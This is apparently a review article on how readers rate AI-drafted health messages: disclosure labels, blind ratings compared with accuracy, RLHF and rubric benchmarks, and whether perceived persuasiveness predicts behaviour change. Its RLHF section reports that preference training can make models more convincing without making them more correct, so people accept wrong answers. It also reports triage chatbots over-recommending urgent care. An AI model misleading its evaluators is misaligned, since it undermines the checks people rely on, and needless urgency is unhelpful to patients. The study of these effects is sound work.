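This design can't show whether a model or a clinician writes the better reply. To test that, researchers must also vary the text, so that some people read a clinician's reply labelled as AI and others read a model's reply labelled as human. They can then estimate how much higher people rate the model's text and how much the AI label lowers ratings, and subtract the second from the first to see how a truthfully labelled AI reply would compare with a clinician's.

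### Replies to patients at Duke

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, varied both who wrote a reply and who readers were told had written it. In late 2023 they surveyed a volunteer patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members responded. The survey used three invented exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. For each patient message, physicians wrote one reply as they normally would, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply appeared with a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label, so some labels were false.

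On five-point scales, GPT-3.5's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction (interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for the reader felt. Labeling a reply as written by AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labeling it as written by a human (0.05 to 0.22), and by 0.09 compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17).

The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had actually written the text, so the effects of the label and the actual author can be added. The table shows the resulting satisfaction scores relative to a physician's reply with a human label.

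| Label | Physician's text | GPT-3.5's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0 | +0.30 |
| None | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| AI | −0.13 | +0.17 |

When both are truthfully labelled, a GPT-3.5 reply therefore still rates 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply, and labelling removes a little under half of the model's lead. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the interval for the remaining lead is about 0.06 to 0.28. Overall, 78% of people were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, and 82% with replies labelled as human.

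The drop in ratings caused by the label is the more reliable estimate, because it compares ratings of the same text with and without the label. The model's lead depends on three replies by GPT-3.5 and three by physicians, and GPT-3.5's tended to be longer and more detailed. The respondents were older and better educated than the members who didn't answer, and they were judging replies to someone else's question.

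Cavalier and colleagues expected people to accept AI more readily for a prescription than for a possible cancer. They found no difference, though they note that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

### The same advice from a doctor, an AI or both

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed participants the same four short exchanges and varied only the stated source of the answers. The exchanges were about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. One group read that the answers came from a physician, another that they came from an AI, and a third, accurately, that they came from a physician working with AI.

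In an experiment with 1,050 people, answers credited to a physician scored higher than those credited to AI for empathy (an SMD of 0.27, or a 58% chance that the answer credited to a physician scores higher) and reliability (0.28). The label did not affect how easy people found the text to understand. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants in the second experiment were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI was involved, with SMDs of at least 0.31.

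At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The share who did so was 18.5% for the AI service, 19.3% for the physicians' service and 22.9% for the combined one, and the differences were not significant. People may be curious about an AI tool even if they would hesitate to follow its advice.

Answers credited to a physician and AI together scored no better than those credited to AI alone, so clinics may not be able to remove the penalty by adding "reviewed by a doctor." In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) suggest a possible reason from their work on news headlines: readers who see an AI label assume that a machine did everything. In their experiments, the penalty disappeared when they explained that AI had played only a limited part. A patient portal has room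 for such an explanation, but a text message hardly does.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, ran a similar experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. The supposed author was a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. People found the advice more credible when it was attributed to the human nurse. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as the supposed author, and sometimes more. For example, readers were wary of advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux, even though the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

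People who were more sceptical of medicine considered the AI nurse more competent, and the human nurse less competent, than other participants did. An AI label can therefore lower ratings on average without lowering them among sceptics, who may be the people clinicians find hardest to persuade.

Landrum and colleagues, and Reis and colleagues in their second experiment, excluded participants who couldn't identify the stated author. Their estimates apply to people who noticed the label, and the average effect would be smaller among patients who skim past it.

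### Labels on campaign messages

Public-health messages written by AI and by people often get similar ratings when readers don't know the source, so a label can lower the AI messages' standing more than it would for other health messages. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) tested 15 anti-vaping messages by Bloom, the open model they had used for folic acid tweets, and 15 real tweets. Their 142 participants, aged 18 to 24, rated how much each message discouraged them from vaping. Half saw accurate source labels and half saw none.

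| Messages | No label | Truthful label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom's | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Real tweets | 4.18 | 4.21 |
| Bloom's lead | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The label removed most of Bloom's lead, a statistically significant change (p = 0.031). Neither the fall in Bloom's scores nor the rise in the tweets' scores was significant alone. When participants ranked all 30 messages, the labels made no significant difference.

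In a follow-up with 183 adults, Lim and Schmälzle asked participants to pick the five best messages. Based on calculations from the published model, a person with average attitudes to AI would pick about 2.6 of Bloom's messages without labels and 2.1 with them. The effect of attitudes on the scores was harder to interpret. Labels lowered the scores of both Bloom's messages and the human tweets among people with the most negative views of AI, and raised both among people with the least negative views, but only the rise for the human tweets was significant.

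Karinshak and colleagues had similarly found that readers rated vaccine messages with an AI label lower than those with a CDC label or no label.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, put labels on real CDC posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as they knew, no AI had been used to make the posts. Among 1,500 US adults, an AI label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, an SMD of about 0.22. Posts labeled "edited by AI" were rated no higher than posts labeled "generated by AI", consistent with Reis and colleagues' finding on joint authorship.

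Long and colleagues also asked participants eight questions about the posts. They estimate that the odds of a correct answer were 17% lower for people who saw an AI label. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average, so 17% lower odds means about 76%, or roughly a quarter of a question fewer out of eight. The paper's conclusion that people who saw the label learned 17% less therefore overstates the effect. The label still seems to have made people read a little less carefully, which a credibility score would not have shown.

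### Labels on corrections of false claims

Ji and Zhang (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans*, compared AI-written and human-written corrections of health misinformation in three studies, using Aristotle's division of persuasion into emotion, logic and the credibility of the speaker. The AI corrections did better on emotion and logic but worse on credibility. An "AI-written" label made corrections seem less persuasive, even when people had written them. This effect was smaller when the researchers drew attention to the quality of the argument, so a correction that explains its reasons clearly may lose less persuasiveness when it is accurately labelled as AI-written.

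Part of the penalty may come from losing a trusted name. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), 543 people in China read a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction credited to AI, a health authority or an unnamed online source. The correction credited to the health authority worked better than the other two, according to Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. A health service that sends an AI-drafted message under its own name keeps some of that advantage.

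Evidence is mixed on whether labels weaken persuasion as well as ratings. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed their COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs with a language model. Confidence in those beliefs fell by 13.76 percentage points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.88 points among those who knew it was an AI.

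In contrast, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) found no significant effect of labeling. AI-written messages about public policy moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw an AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw a human label. The interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the label could still have reduced the effect by up to about 30%. The two experiments differ in subject and in whether people talked with the model, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

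### Flagging problems in exercise messages

In *Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 630 adults aged 40 and over to read 80 AI-written text messages about moving more and sitting less. Participants flagged any messages that seemed culturally insensitive or had other problems, but did not score them. Of nearly 50,000 judgements on each question, 4.9% were flags for insensitivity and 6.1% for quality, or about four and five messages per person, respectively.

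The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that AI had written the messages. These participants flagged cultural insensitivity more often, as did participants with a favourable attitude to AI. Tabaczynski suggests, in the University of Michigan's *A pocket-sized personal trainer* (2026), that people who like AI may know more about its biases. By contrast, Reis and colleagues found that participants who saw more opportunities than risks in medical AI gave higher ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI. The results may differ because spotting faults and giving an overall score are different tasks.

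Most complaints about quality concerned relevance. One message suggested dancing to someone who doesn't dance, and another suggested standing during the morning coffee to someone who doesn't drink it. Messages about sitting less drew more complaints than messages about moving more.

The study included no human-written messages, so the 5% and 6% can't show whether AI did better or worse than a health coach would have. The messages had also gone through about 18 rounds of internal review, during which the team revised its prompts and checked the output. Messages that an app writes and sends without review might be flagged more often.

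### The label's cost against the blind lead

Blind ratings overstate how well readers will receive a model's message when they know who wrote it. Whether the model keeps its lead depends mostly on how large the lead was in the blind ratings.

Howcroft and colleagues' pooled SMD for empathy was 0.87, and the label lowered ratings by an SMD of 0.27 in the first experiment by Reis and colleagues. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.60, which lowers the chance that the model's reply seems more empathic from 73% to 66%. This is only a rough estimate because the studies had different readers and texts. The same reduction could eliminate smaller leads. It would put the neurologists who answered questions about multiple sclerosis ahead of ChatGPT, which led them by only 0.15, and could erase GPT-3's lead over the CDC, which was between 0.1 and 0.33.

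Broader evidence suggests a penalty of similar size. *Descriptive Statistics*, the output of a meta-analysis, covers 440 results from 76,142 people on how they respond to AI compared with a human in the same role. On average, people responded less favorably to AI (SMD −0.21). The difference was similar in health care (−0.19) but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The penalty was −0.27 when the human was an expert and almost zero when the human was not. It was also smaller in work published from 2020 onwards (−0.12) than in 2015–2019 (−0.42). The data end in 2023 and cover tasks as different as investing and driving, so they are only background for health messages.

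Readers may be getting used to AI, but disclosing its use still lowers ratings in some settings. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports this effect consistently across 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, including for texts that people had written with AI's help. Haag and colleagues' unblinded phase was too small to show whether the same is true of exercise prompts.

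### Whether to tell patients

Cavalier and colleagues think health systems should disclose the use of AI even though disclosure lowers satisfaction. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of a message, and that concealing it would widen the gap in knowledge and power between clinicians and patients. The ethicists they cite base the duty to disclose on respect for autonomy, regardless of its effect on satisfaction. Patients who would rather not take advice from a machine can act on that preference only if they are told when a machine wrote the message.

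The opposing worry is that patients will ignore good advice because it is labelled as AI-written. Reis and colleagues regard the lower ratings as a bias that researchers should find ways to counteract, since every group read the same text. Disclosing AI use could harm someone's health if it discourages them from having a colonoscopy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that not disclosing it would be the most effective short-term strategy if AI messages work better and nobody detects them. But they call this ethically questionable and would prefer organisations to avoid AI unless its other benefits make up for the loss of credibility.

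The effect of a label depends partly on who readers assume wrote the message when there is none. Satisfaction at Duke was about the same with a human label as with no label, and Cavalier and colleagues suspect that people assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. Readers of the policy messages were less sure. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written them, 31% thought AI had, and the rest didn't know. A reply from a named doctor's account suggests a human author far more strongly than an anonymous text does. If AI drafted the reply and nobody tells the patient, the patient is left with a false belief about their own doctor, which is more serious than not saying who drafted a vaccination poster.

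Concealing AI use can also reduce trust if readers find out later. After one group had read the posts, Long and colleagues told them that news reports had found the CDC was using AI and had chosen not to disclose it. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than people who had seen the AI label from the start. The wording made the concealment sound deliberate, so an accidental failure to disclose might reduce trust less.

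The ratings also give little reason not to tell patients that a model wrote a reply. At Duke, labeling lowered ratings by 0.09 points compared with no label, and the model's text still rated higher. The case for not telling readers is stronger for campaigns, where the model's lead in blind ratings may be smaller than the drop from labeling, but a health agency can also have people write those messages.

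Labelling messages as AI-written, however, is easier to defend as honesty than as protection against bad advice. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people accurate and deliberately false science posts written by GPT-4. According to The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, the label made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible.

The remaining choice is how to word the notice, including where the law already requires one. The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare notice tells patients little and a full technical explanation may overwhelm them. At Duke, 893 people ranked five notices, and a third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Duke is adopting it. It is accurate if the doctor rewrote the draft, but if the doctor approved the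 draft unchanged, it credits the doctor with the model's writing. The ranking doesn't show that this notice avoids the penalty, and the results for "human + AI" and "edited by AI" suggest that it may not.

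## Ratings compared with accuracy and safety

The advice in a health message can be wrong no matter who signs it, and the people who receive it are poorly equipped to notice. *What's the Difference?* (2026), in a discussion of self-diagnosis with AI, explains that laypeople have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation because they aren't trained to weigh one diagnosis against another. If their ratings hardly depend on accuracy, bad advice can still get a high score.

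### Trust in accurate and inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with a "yes" counting for 3 points, a "maybe" for 2 and a "no" for 1. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points formed a high-accuracy group, and the rest formed a low-accuracy group.

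In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, of which 30 were high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy. Participants imagined that they had asked the questions themselves.

| Judgement | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
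| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

GPT-3's accurate answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. Its low-accuracy answers had slightly higher averages than the doctors' answers in every row, but none of those differences was significant. Participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers only a little more than its inaccurate ones. The standardized mean difference is about 0.2, so a randomly chosen rating of an accurate answer would be higher than one of an inaccurate answer about 56% of the time.

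Length doesn't explain these results, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and GPT-3's averaged 44 and 40. This is one of the few comparisons in which the model didn't write more than the people.

The low-accuracy group can include answers that no physician called wrong. For example, an answer with three "maybes" and a "yes" has 9 points and counts as low accuracy. The physicians also scored only accuracy, completeness and strength, not harm. The article's warning that people would follow "potentially harmful" advice therefore goes further than the evidence.

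Those four physicians also knew they were judging AI answers. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians rate GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). Three physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers much lower than the doctors'. Part of the 44% may therefore reflect distrust of AI. If so, the laypeople who rated the low-accuracy answers as highly as the doctors' were less mistaken than they seem.

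GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models make far fewer mistakes. Shekar and colleagues expect their finding about readers to apply to newer models too, which is reasonable because a better model doesn't give laypeople more medical knowledge.

### Fact-checks that readers preferred

Readers can also prefer a text that scores worse on the measures communication researchers use. For *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (2025), Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues collected 1,498 articles by professional fact-checkers about COVID-19 claims. They instructed GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B to write articles about the same claims and to consider sources, evidence and other explanations.

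Software then scored the style of both sets. The models' articles scored lower on persuasive strategies, including the use of evidence and claims to credibility. They also expressed less certainty, though that difference was smaller, and reading them required a higher level of education.

In the second half of the study, 99 US adults each compared five pairs of articles, giving 495 responses. They did not know that AI was involved, and the researchers limited the human-written articles to those of 250 to 350 words so that length would not reveal the source.

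| Which article... | Preferred the model's |
| --- | --- |
| uses clearer language? | 62.2% |
| gives all the necessary information? | 62.0% |
| is more persuasive? | 61.8% |

About 29% of responses favoured the human article on persuasiveness, and the rest expressed no preference. Human articles in the full collection averaged 765 words, so readers saw only unusually short ones, which may not be the fact-checkers' best work.

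Zhou and colleagues conclude that readers may put structure, a neutral tone and a professional appearance ahead of careful reasoning. The software scores are weak evidence about careful reasoning, because a program that detects evidence-like wording can't tell whether the evidence is good. In a regression, the evidence and certainty scores also did not significantly predict which article people preferred. The study therefore shows that readers' preferences and the software scores reflect different qualities, but it doesn't show that the readers were wrong.

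Readers praised the models' articles for getting to the point and staying calm, and described some human-written ones as "angry" or "accusatory". Many thought the models' articles sounded more professional because they cited reputable organisations. Zhou and colleagues note that models create this impression even when a citation is wrong or the source doesn't exist. Readers would have to look up the references to find such errors. In a separate stress test of chatbots, none produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts, according to ScienceAlert.

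Zhou and colleagues' accuracy figure, a recall of about 94%, covers only whether the models classified the claims correctly. It doesn't cover the details in the explanations that the readers compared.

### How training produces text that people rate highly

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences, so it would be surprising if people did not like the results. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in outline it works like this:

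1. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it further on good answers written by people.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score that predicts which one people will pick.
4. The developers adjust the first model so that it writes answers with higher predicted scores, and often repeat the process with new choices.

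The reward model usually links scores to choices with this formula, in which r is the score of an answer:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

In an invented example, a warm tone and clear layout earn an answer one point, and a medical error loses it two points if the reader notices. Answer A is polished but wrong, and answer B is plain but correct. People who miss the error pick A 73% of the time. People who notice it rate A one point below B and pick it 27% of the time. If one person in five notices, A gets 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64% of the choices. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score the wrong answer higher, and the next round of training makes such answers more likely. This happens even though nobody in the example wants wrong answers, because few people notice the error and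 everyone notices the tone.

Blind rating studies use almost the same task that developers had already tuned ChatGPT for. Ayers and colleagues, for example, asked clinicians to choose between two anonymous replies. Nobody had trained the physicians on Reddit, or the dietitians whose website answers Ayres and colleagues collected, to win such comparisons. The ratings therefore partly measure the quality that training optimised. They can still matter to patients, who may well benefit from a kind and clear reply. But a high score is weaker evidence of good medical content, because the model would probably get one whether or not its medical content was good.

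In experiments outside health, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing people that its answers were right but no better at getting them right, and people accepted more wrong answers as correct.

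Length can have a similar effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding a model only for longer answers gave most of the improvement they had seen from this kind of training in their tests. Such training may also explain some of the extra length in chatbots' replies to patients.

Preference training improves accuracy where the people choosing between answers can recognise it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the trained model's answers, and that on a test of common misconceptions it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original GPT-3.

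### What raters notice

Defenders of rating studies can therefore reply that raters also reward correct content, especially when they are clinicians. In the invented example, if nine people in ten notice the error, the polished wrong answer is chosen only 32% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a rating study, so specialists' ratings are better evidence about content than laypeople's.

*Large AI Models in Dental Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 47 paediatric dentists and 101 parents rated answers to 15 common questions in children's dentistry without knowing whether experts or chatbots had written them. The dentists rated the experts' answers significantly higher on 13 of the 15 questions. The parents' ratings did not differ significantly on eight, and in some cases they rated the chatbots' answers as highly as the experts' or higher. The chatbots, ChatGPT-4o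 and Gemini Advanced, are no longer current. The difference between the dentists' and parents' ratings is more informative than the chatbots' scores, because both groups read the same answers.

Clinicians can also distinguish a helpful style from factual accuracy when researchers ask about both. For *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), seven physicians scored four models' answers about type 2 diabetes on five dimensions. One model, ERNIE Bot, scored well for its direct, step-by-step instructions, but its factual accuracy was poor on questions where safety was at stake. A single overall rating could have hidden this difference.

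Developers have also turned to physicians to judge responses. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians from 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and their feedback informs how ChatGPT answers health questions. Physicians will catch many errors that laypeople would miss, so their feedback should make the model's answers more accurate as well as more appealing.

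Specialist review works best for mistakes in what an answer says. Even a specialist may overlook something the answer should have contained, particularly when the rest reads well. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' blind test detected no difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors. There may have been none, or three quick judgements per answer may have been too few to detect one.

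### Grading answers against a checklist

Researchers can reduce the influence of style by deciding beforehand what a good answer must contain. For each question, they write a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points, with negative points for harmful content. A grader checks the answer against the rubric. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn, and negative scores are set to zero.

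Here is an invented rubric for someone who writes that they have had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Tells them not to drive themselves | +5 |
| Uses plain words | +3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 |

The reply "Call an ambulance now. Don't drive" meets all three positive criteria and scores 18 / 18 = 1. A sympathetic reply of 200 plain words that suggests resting and seeing a doctor tomorrow earns 3 − 8 = −5 points, so its score is set to 0. Blinded raters comparing the two for empathy would probably rate the sympathetic reply higher.

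OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies this method to 5,000 realistic conversations. The 262 physicians who helped build it wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty, according to TechRound. The GPT-4.1 model grades the responses, and OpenAI found that the model's judgements matched physicians' about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

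OpenAI also had physicians write answers to the HealthBench conversations. Physicians working alone scored lowest. Physicians who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers. OpenAI acknowledges that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so the test may favor chatbots.

Scores have since risen quickly. In an OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scores 32.0%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 with extended reasoning 67.2%. On a stricter subset of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, the same models scored 88.7%, 92.8% and 95.7%. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 35 points on the full test and 7 on the subset, so most of the progress is on finer points than the ones physicians most clearly agree on.

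An average score also doesn't show how bad the worst answers are. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance on HealthBench fell by a third when graders counted the worst case instead of the average.

The successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), covers questions that clinicians ask. It has 525 cases, and its scoring procedure adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, because longer answers can do better in automated grading. Physicians wrote the comparison answers with unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the results:

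| Writer | Score out of 100 | Difference from physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 measures how much of a demanding checklist their answers covered, so it doesn't mean that they were wrong more than half the time. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

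The ranking also depends heavily on the product. GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher than the physicians without the clinical workspace and gained another 11 points with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the physicians, and Grok 4.2 was well behind them. A hospital can't infer from the top result that the model it has licensed will outperform its staff.

Rubrics partly share the problem with preference training. Developers can use them as training rewards, an approach found in the literature that *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) builds on, and OpenAI turns its physicians' feedback into rubrics. A model trained on one set of physicians' criteria may do especially well on a test with similar criteria. This is less of a concern than training on ratings of style, because a checklist that requires the right emergency advice is a good thing to train on.

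### Error rates in 2026

Current models give much better health advice than the ones in most rating studies. In June 2026, OpenAI published a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but without AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses for accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to all free users, above the physicians and above older models. They also found that it missed warning signs and failed to refer people to care less often. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the Reddit study, in which volunteers wrote hurried replies.

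*First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark that measures how often a model's recommendations could lead to severe harm if a clinician simply followed them. In each case, a primary-care clinician consults a specialist. Experts assessed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report updated results in which the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% of cases for the best model, GPT-5.5, to 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick.

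Klaus and MacCarthy stretch these figures by treating them as a measure of the advice that millions of people get from chatbots. The cases are harder than everyday questions, since a family doctor doesn't consult a specialist about a sore throat. The figures alone also don't show whether a doctor would have done better. Even so, they are far too high for anyone to follow a model's advice in such cases without checking it.

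The most important result for ratings is that omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. An attentive rater can notice a false statement but is less likely to notice that a fluent paragraph leaves out a test or warning. Rubrics detect omissions because they list the necessary points in advance.

Other figures seem inconsistent with these because they measure different things. The Decoder reports that before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The doctors asked ordinary working questions and judged the answers by reading them. The NOHARM study used harder cases and graded the answers against a list that included what they should have contained.

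CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on a stress test in which researchers worded questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the headline figure doesn't show how often ordinary questions get poor answers. The test is more useful for comparing types of question. Experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones.

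Language models can also be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots were good at recognising emergencies but tended to recommend more urgent care than people needed. Raters may see such advice as responsible, although it sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

### Good answers and poor decisions

A correct answer helps only if the person asking comes away knowing what to do. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Nearly 1,300 people in the UK took part, and the study used ten medical scenarios, such as a headache after a night of drinking or a new mother's exhaustion. According to Citizen Digital's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, the researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or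 Command R+, or to a control group that used internet search engines. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, for example whether to go to an emergency room.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports both sets of results:

| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
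| Identify the condition | 95% | Under 35% |
| Choose the right action | Over 56% | About 44% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. The success rate for identifying conditions was almost two-thirds lower when members of the public talked with the models than when the models were tested alone.

Participants often left out relevant details, and some misunderstood the options the chatbot gave them or ignored its advice, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Doctors learn to ask for the details patients leave out. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

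Blind ratings and rubrics both miss errors that come from an incomplete question, because the rater or grader judges the answer to the question as written. If the question omits the symptom that matters, a clear and friendly answer can deserve its high score and still mislead the person. The problem is smaller for exercise prompts, where an app supplies the data and nobody has to describe a symptom. For replies from a clinic, the size of the problem depends on whether the model can see the patient's record.

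The order of the information also matters. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, includes a reply to someone who writes only "I feel dizzy." The reply contains relevant medical content but leaves the one necessary step, asking about the symptoms, until the very end. A dizzy reader may never get that far, though a rater at a desk would easily find the question.

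The three models in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones have improved on the weakness that did the most damage there, which was failing to ask for missing context. OpenAI's physician panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant did this less often than older models or physicians did. That should help people who don't know what to mention, but not necessarily those who misread or ignore the advice. Measuring the combined effect would require another trial in which members of the public consult the models.

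## Do higher-rated messages change behaviour?

The Oxford researchers measured what people decided after consulting a chatbot. Testing whether a message changes behaviour requires a similar measure, such as appointments booked or steps walked. Collecting that data is slow, so health campaigns often ask a sample of the target audience how persuasive each draft is and send the one with the highest score. A team that picks an LLM's messages because they were rated higher is taking the same shortcut, and communication researchers were debating how well it works before LLMs wrote any health messages.

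### How often the higher-rated message wins

In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe of Northwestern University reviewed studies that measured both how persuasive people thought messages were and how the same messages actually affected attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Across 151 comparisons, the message that people rated as more persuasive was also the more effective one in 58% of cases. This was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, as Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023) also report in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*.

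If the 151 comparisons were independent, the interval around the 58% would run from about 50% to 66%. Several came from the same studies, so the real interval is probably wider. The ratings may therefore help a little or not at all, but they are probably not right much more than two times in three. O'Keefe also compared how each study's messages ranked on the two measures. The average correlation across 35 studies was −0.05, which is practically zero, whereas identical rankings would give a correlation of 1.

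Advertisers also have trouble predicting which messages will work. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* compares several ways of predicting which of two advertisements will do better. Copy testing, in which consumers react to the advertisements beforehand, was right for 59% of pairs, and expert judgement was right for 55%. Scoring each advertisement on how closely it followed established principles of persuasion was right for 75%. The study measured success by whether people remembered the advertisement the next day, not whether they bought anything. Still, the low figure for experts is a reason not to assume that clinicians can predict which prompt will get a patient to exercise.

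### What the defenders' correlations show

Defenders of ratings rely mostly on correlations. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard and colleagues pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41, adjusted upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, between how persuasive people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. Noar and colleagues, on whose recommendations Jongenelis and colleagues based their scale, defend ratings with six studies of tobacco campaigns that followed people over time. When people rated the anti-smoking messages higher, they later had stronger intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and were more likely to change their smoking (0.20).

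O'Keefe accepts these correlations, which show that people who rate a message highly tend to be the people who change. But a campaign team needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating changes more people, and O'Keefe argues that the correlations can hold even when it doesn't.

In this invented example, six people each rate one message from 1 to 7, and researchers then record how many minutes they walk.

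| Message | Ratings | Minutes walked | Average rating | Average minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 10, 20, 30 | 5 | 20 |
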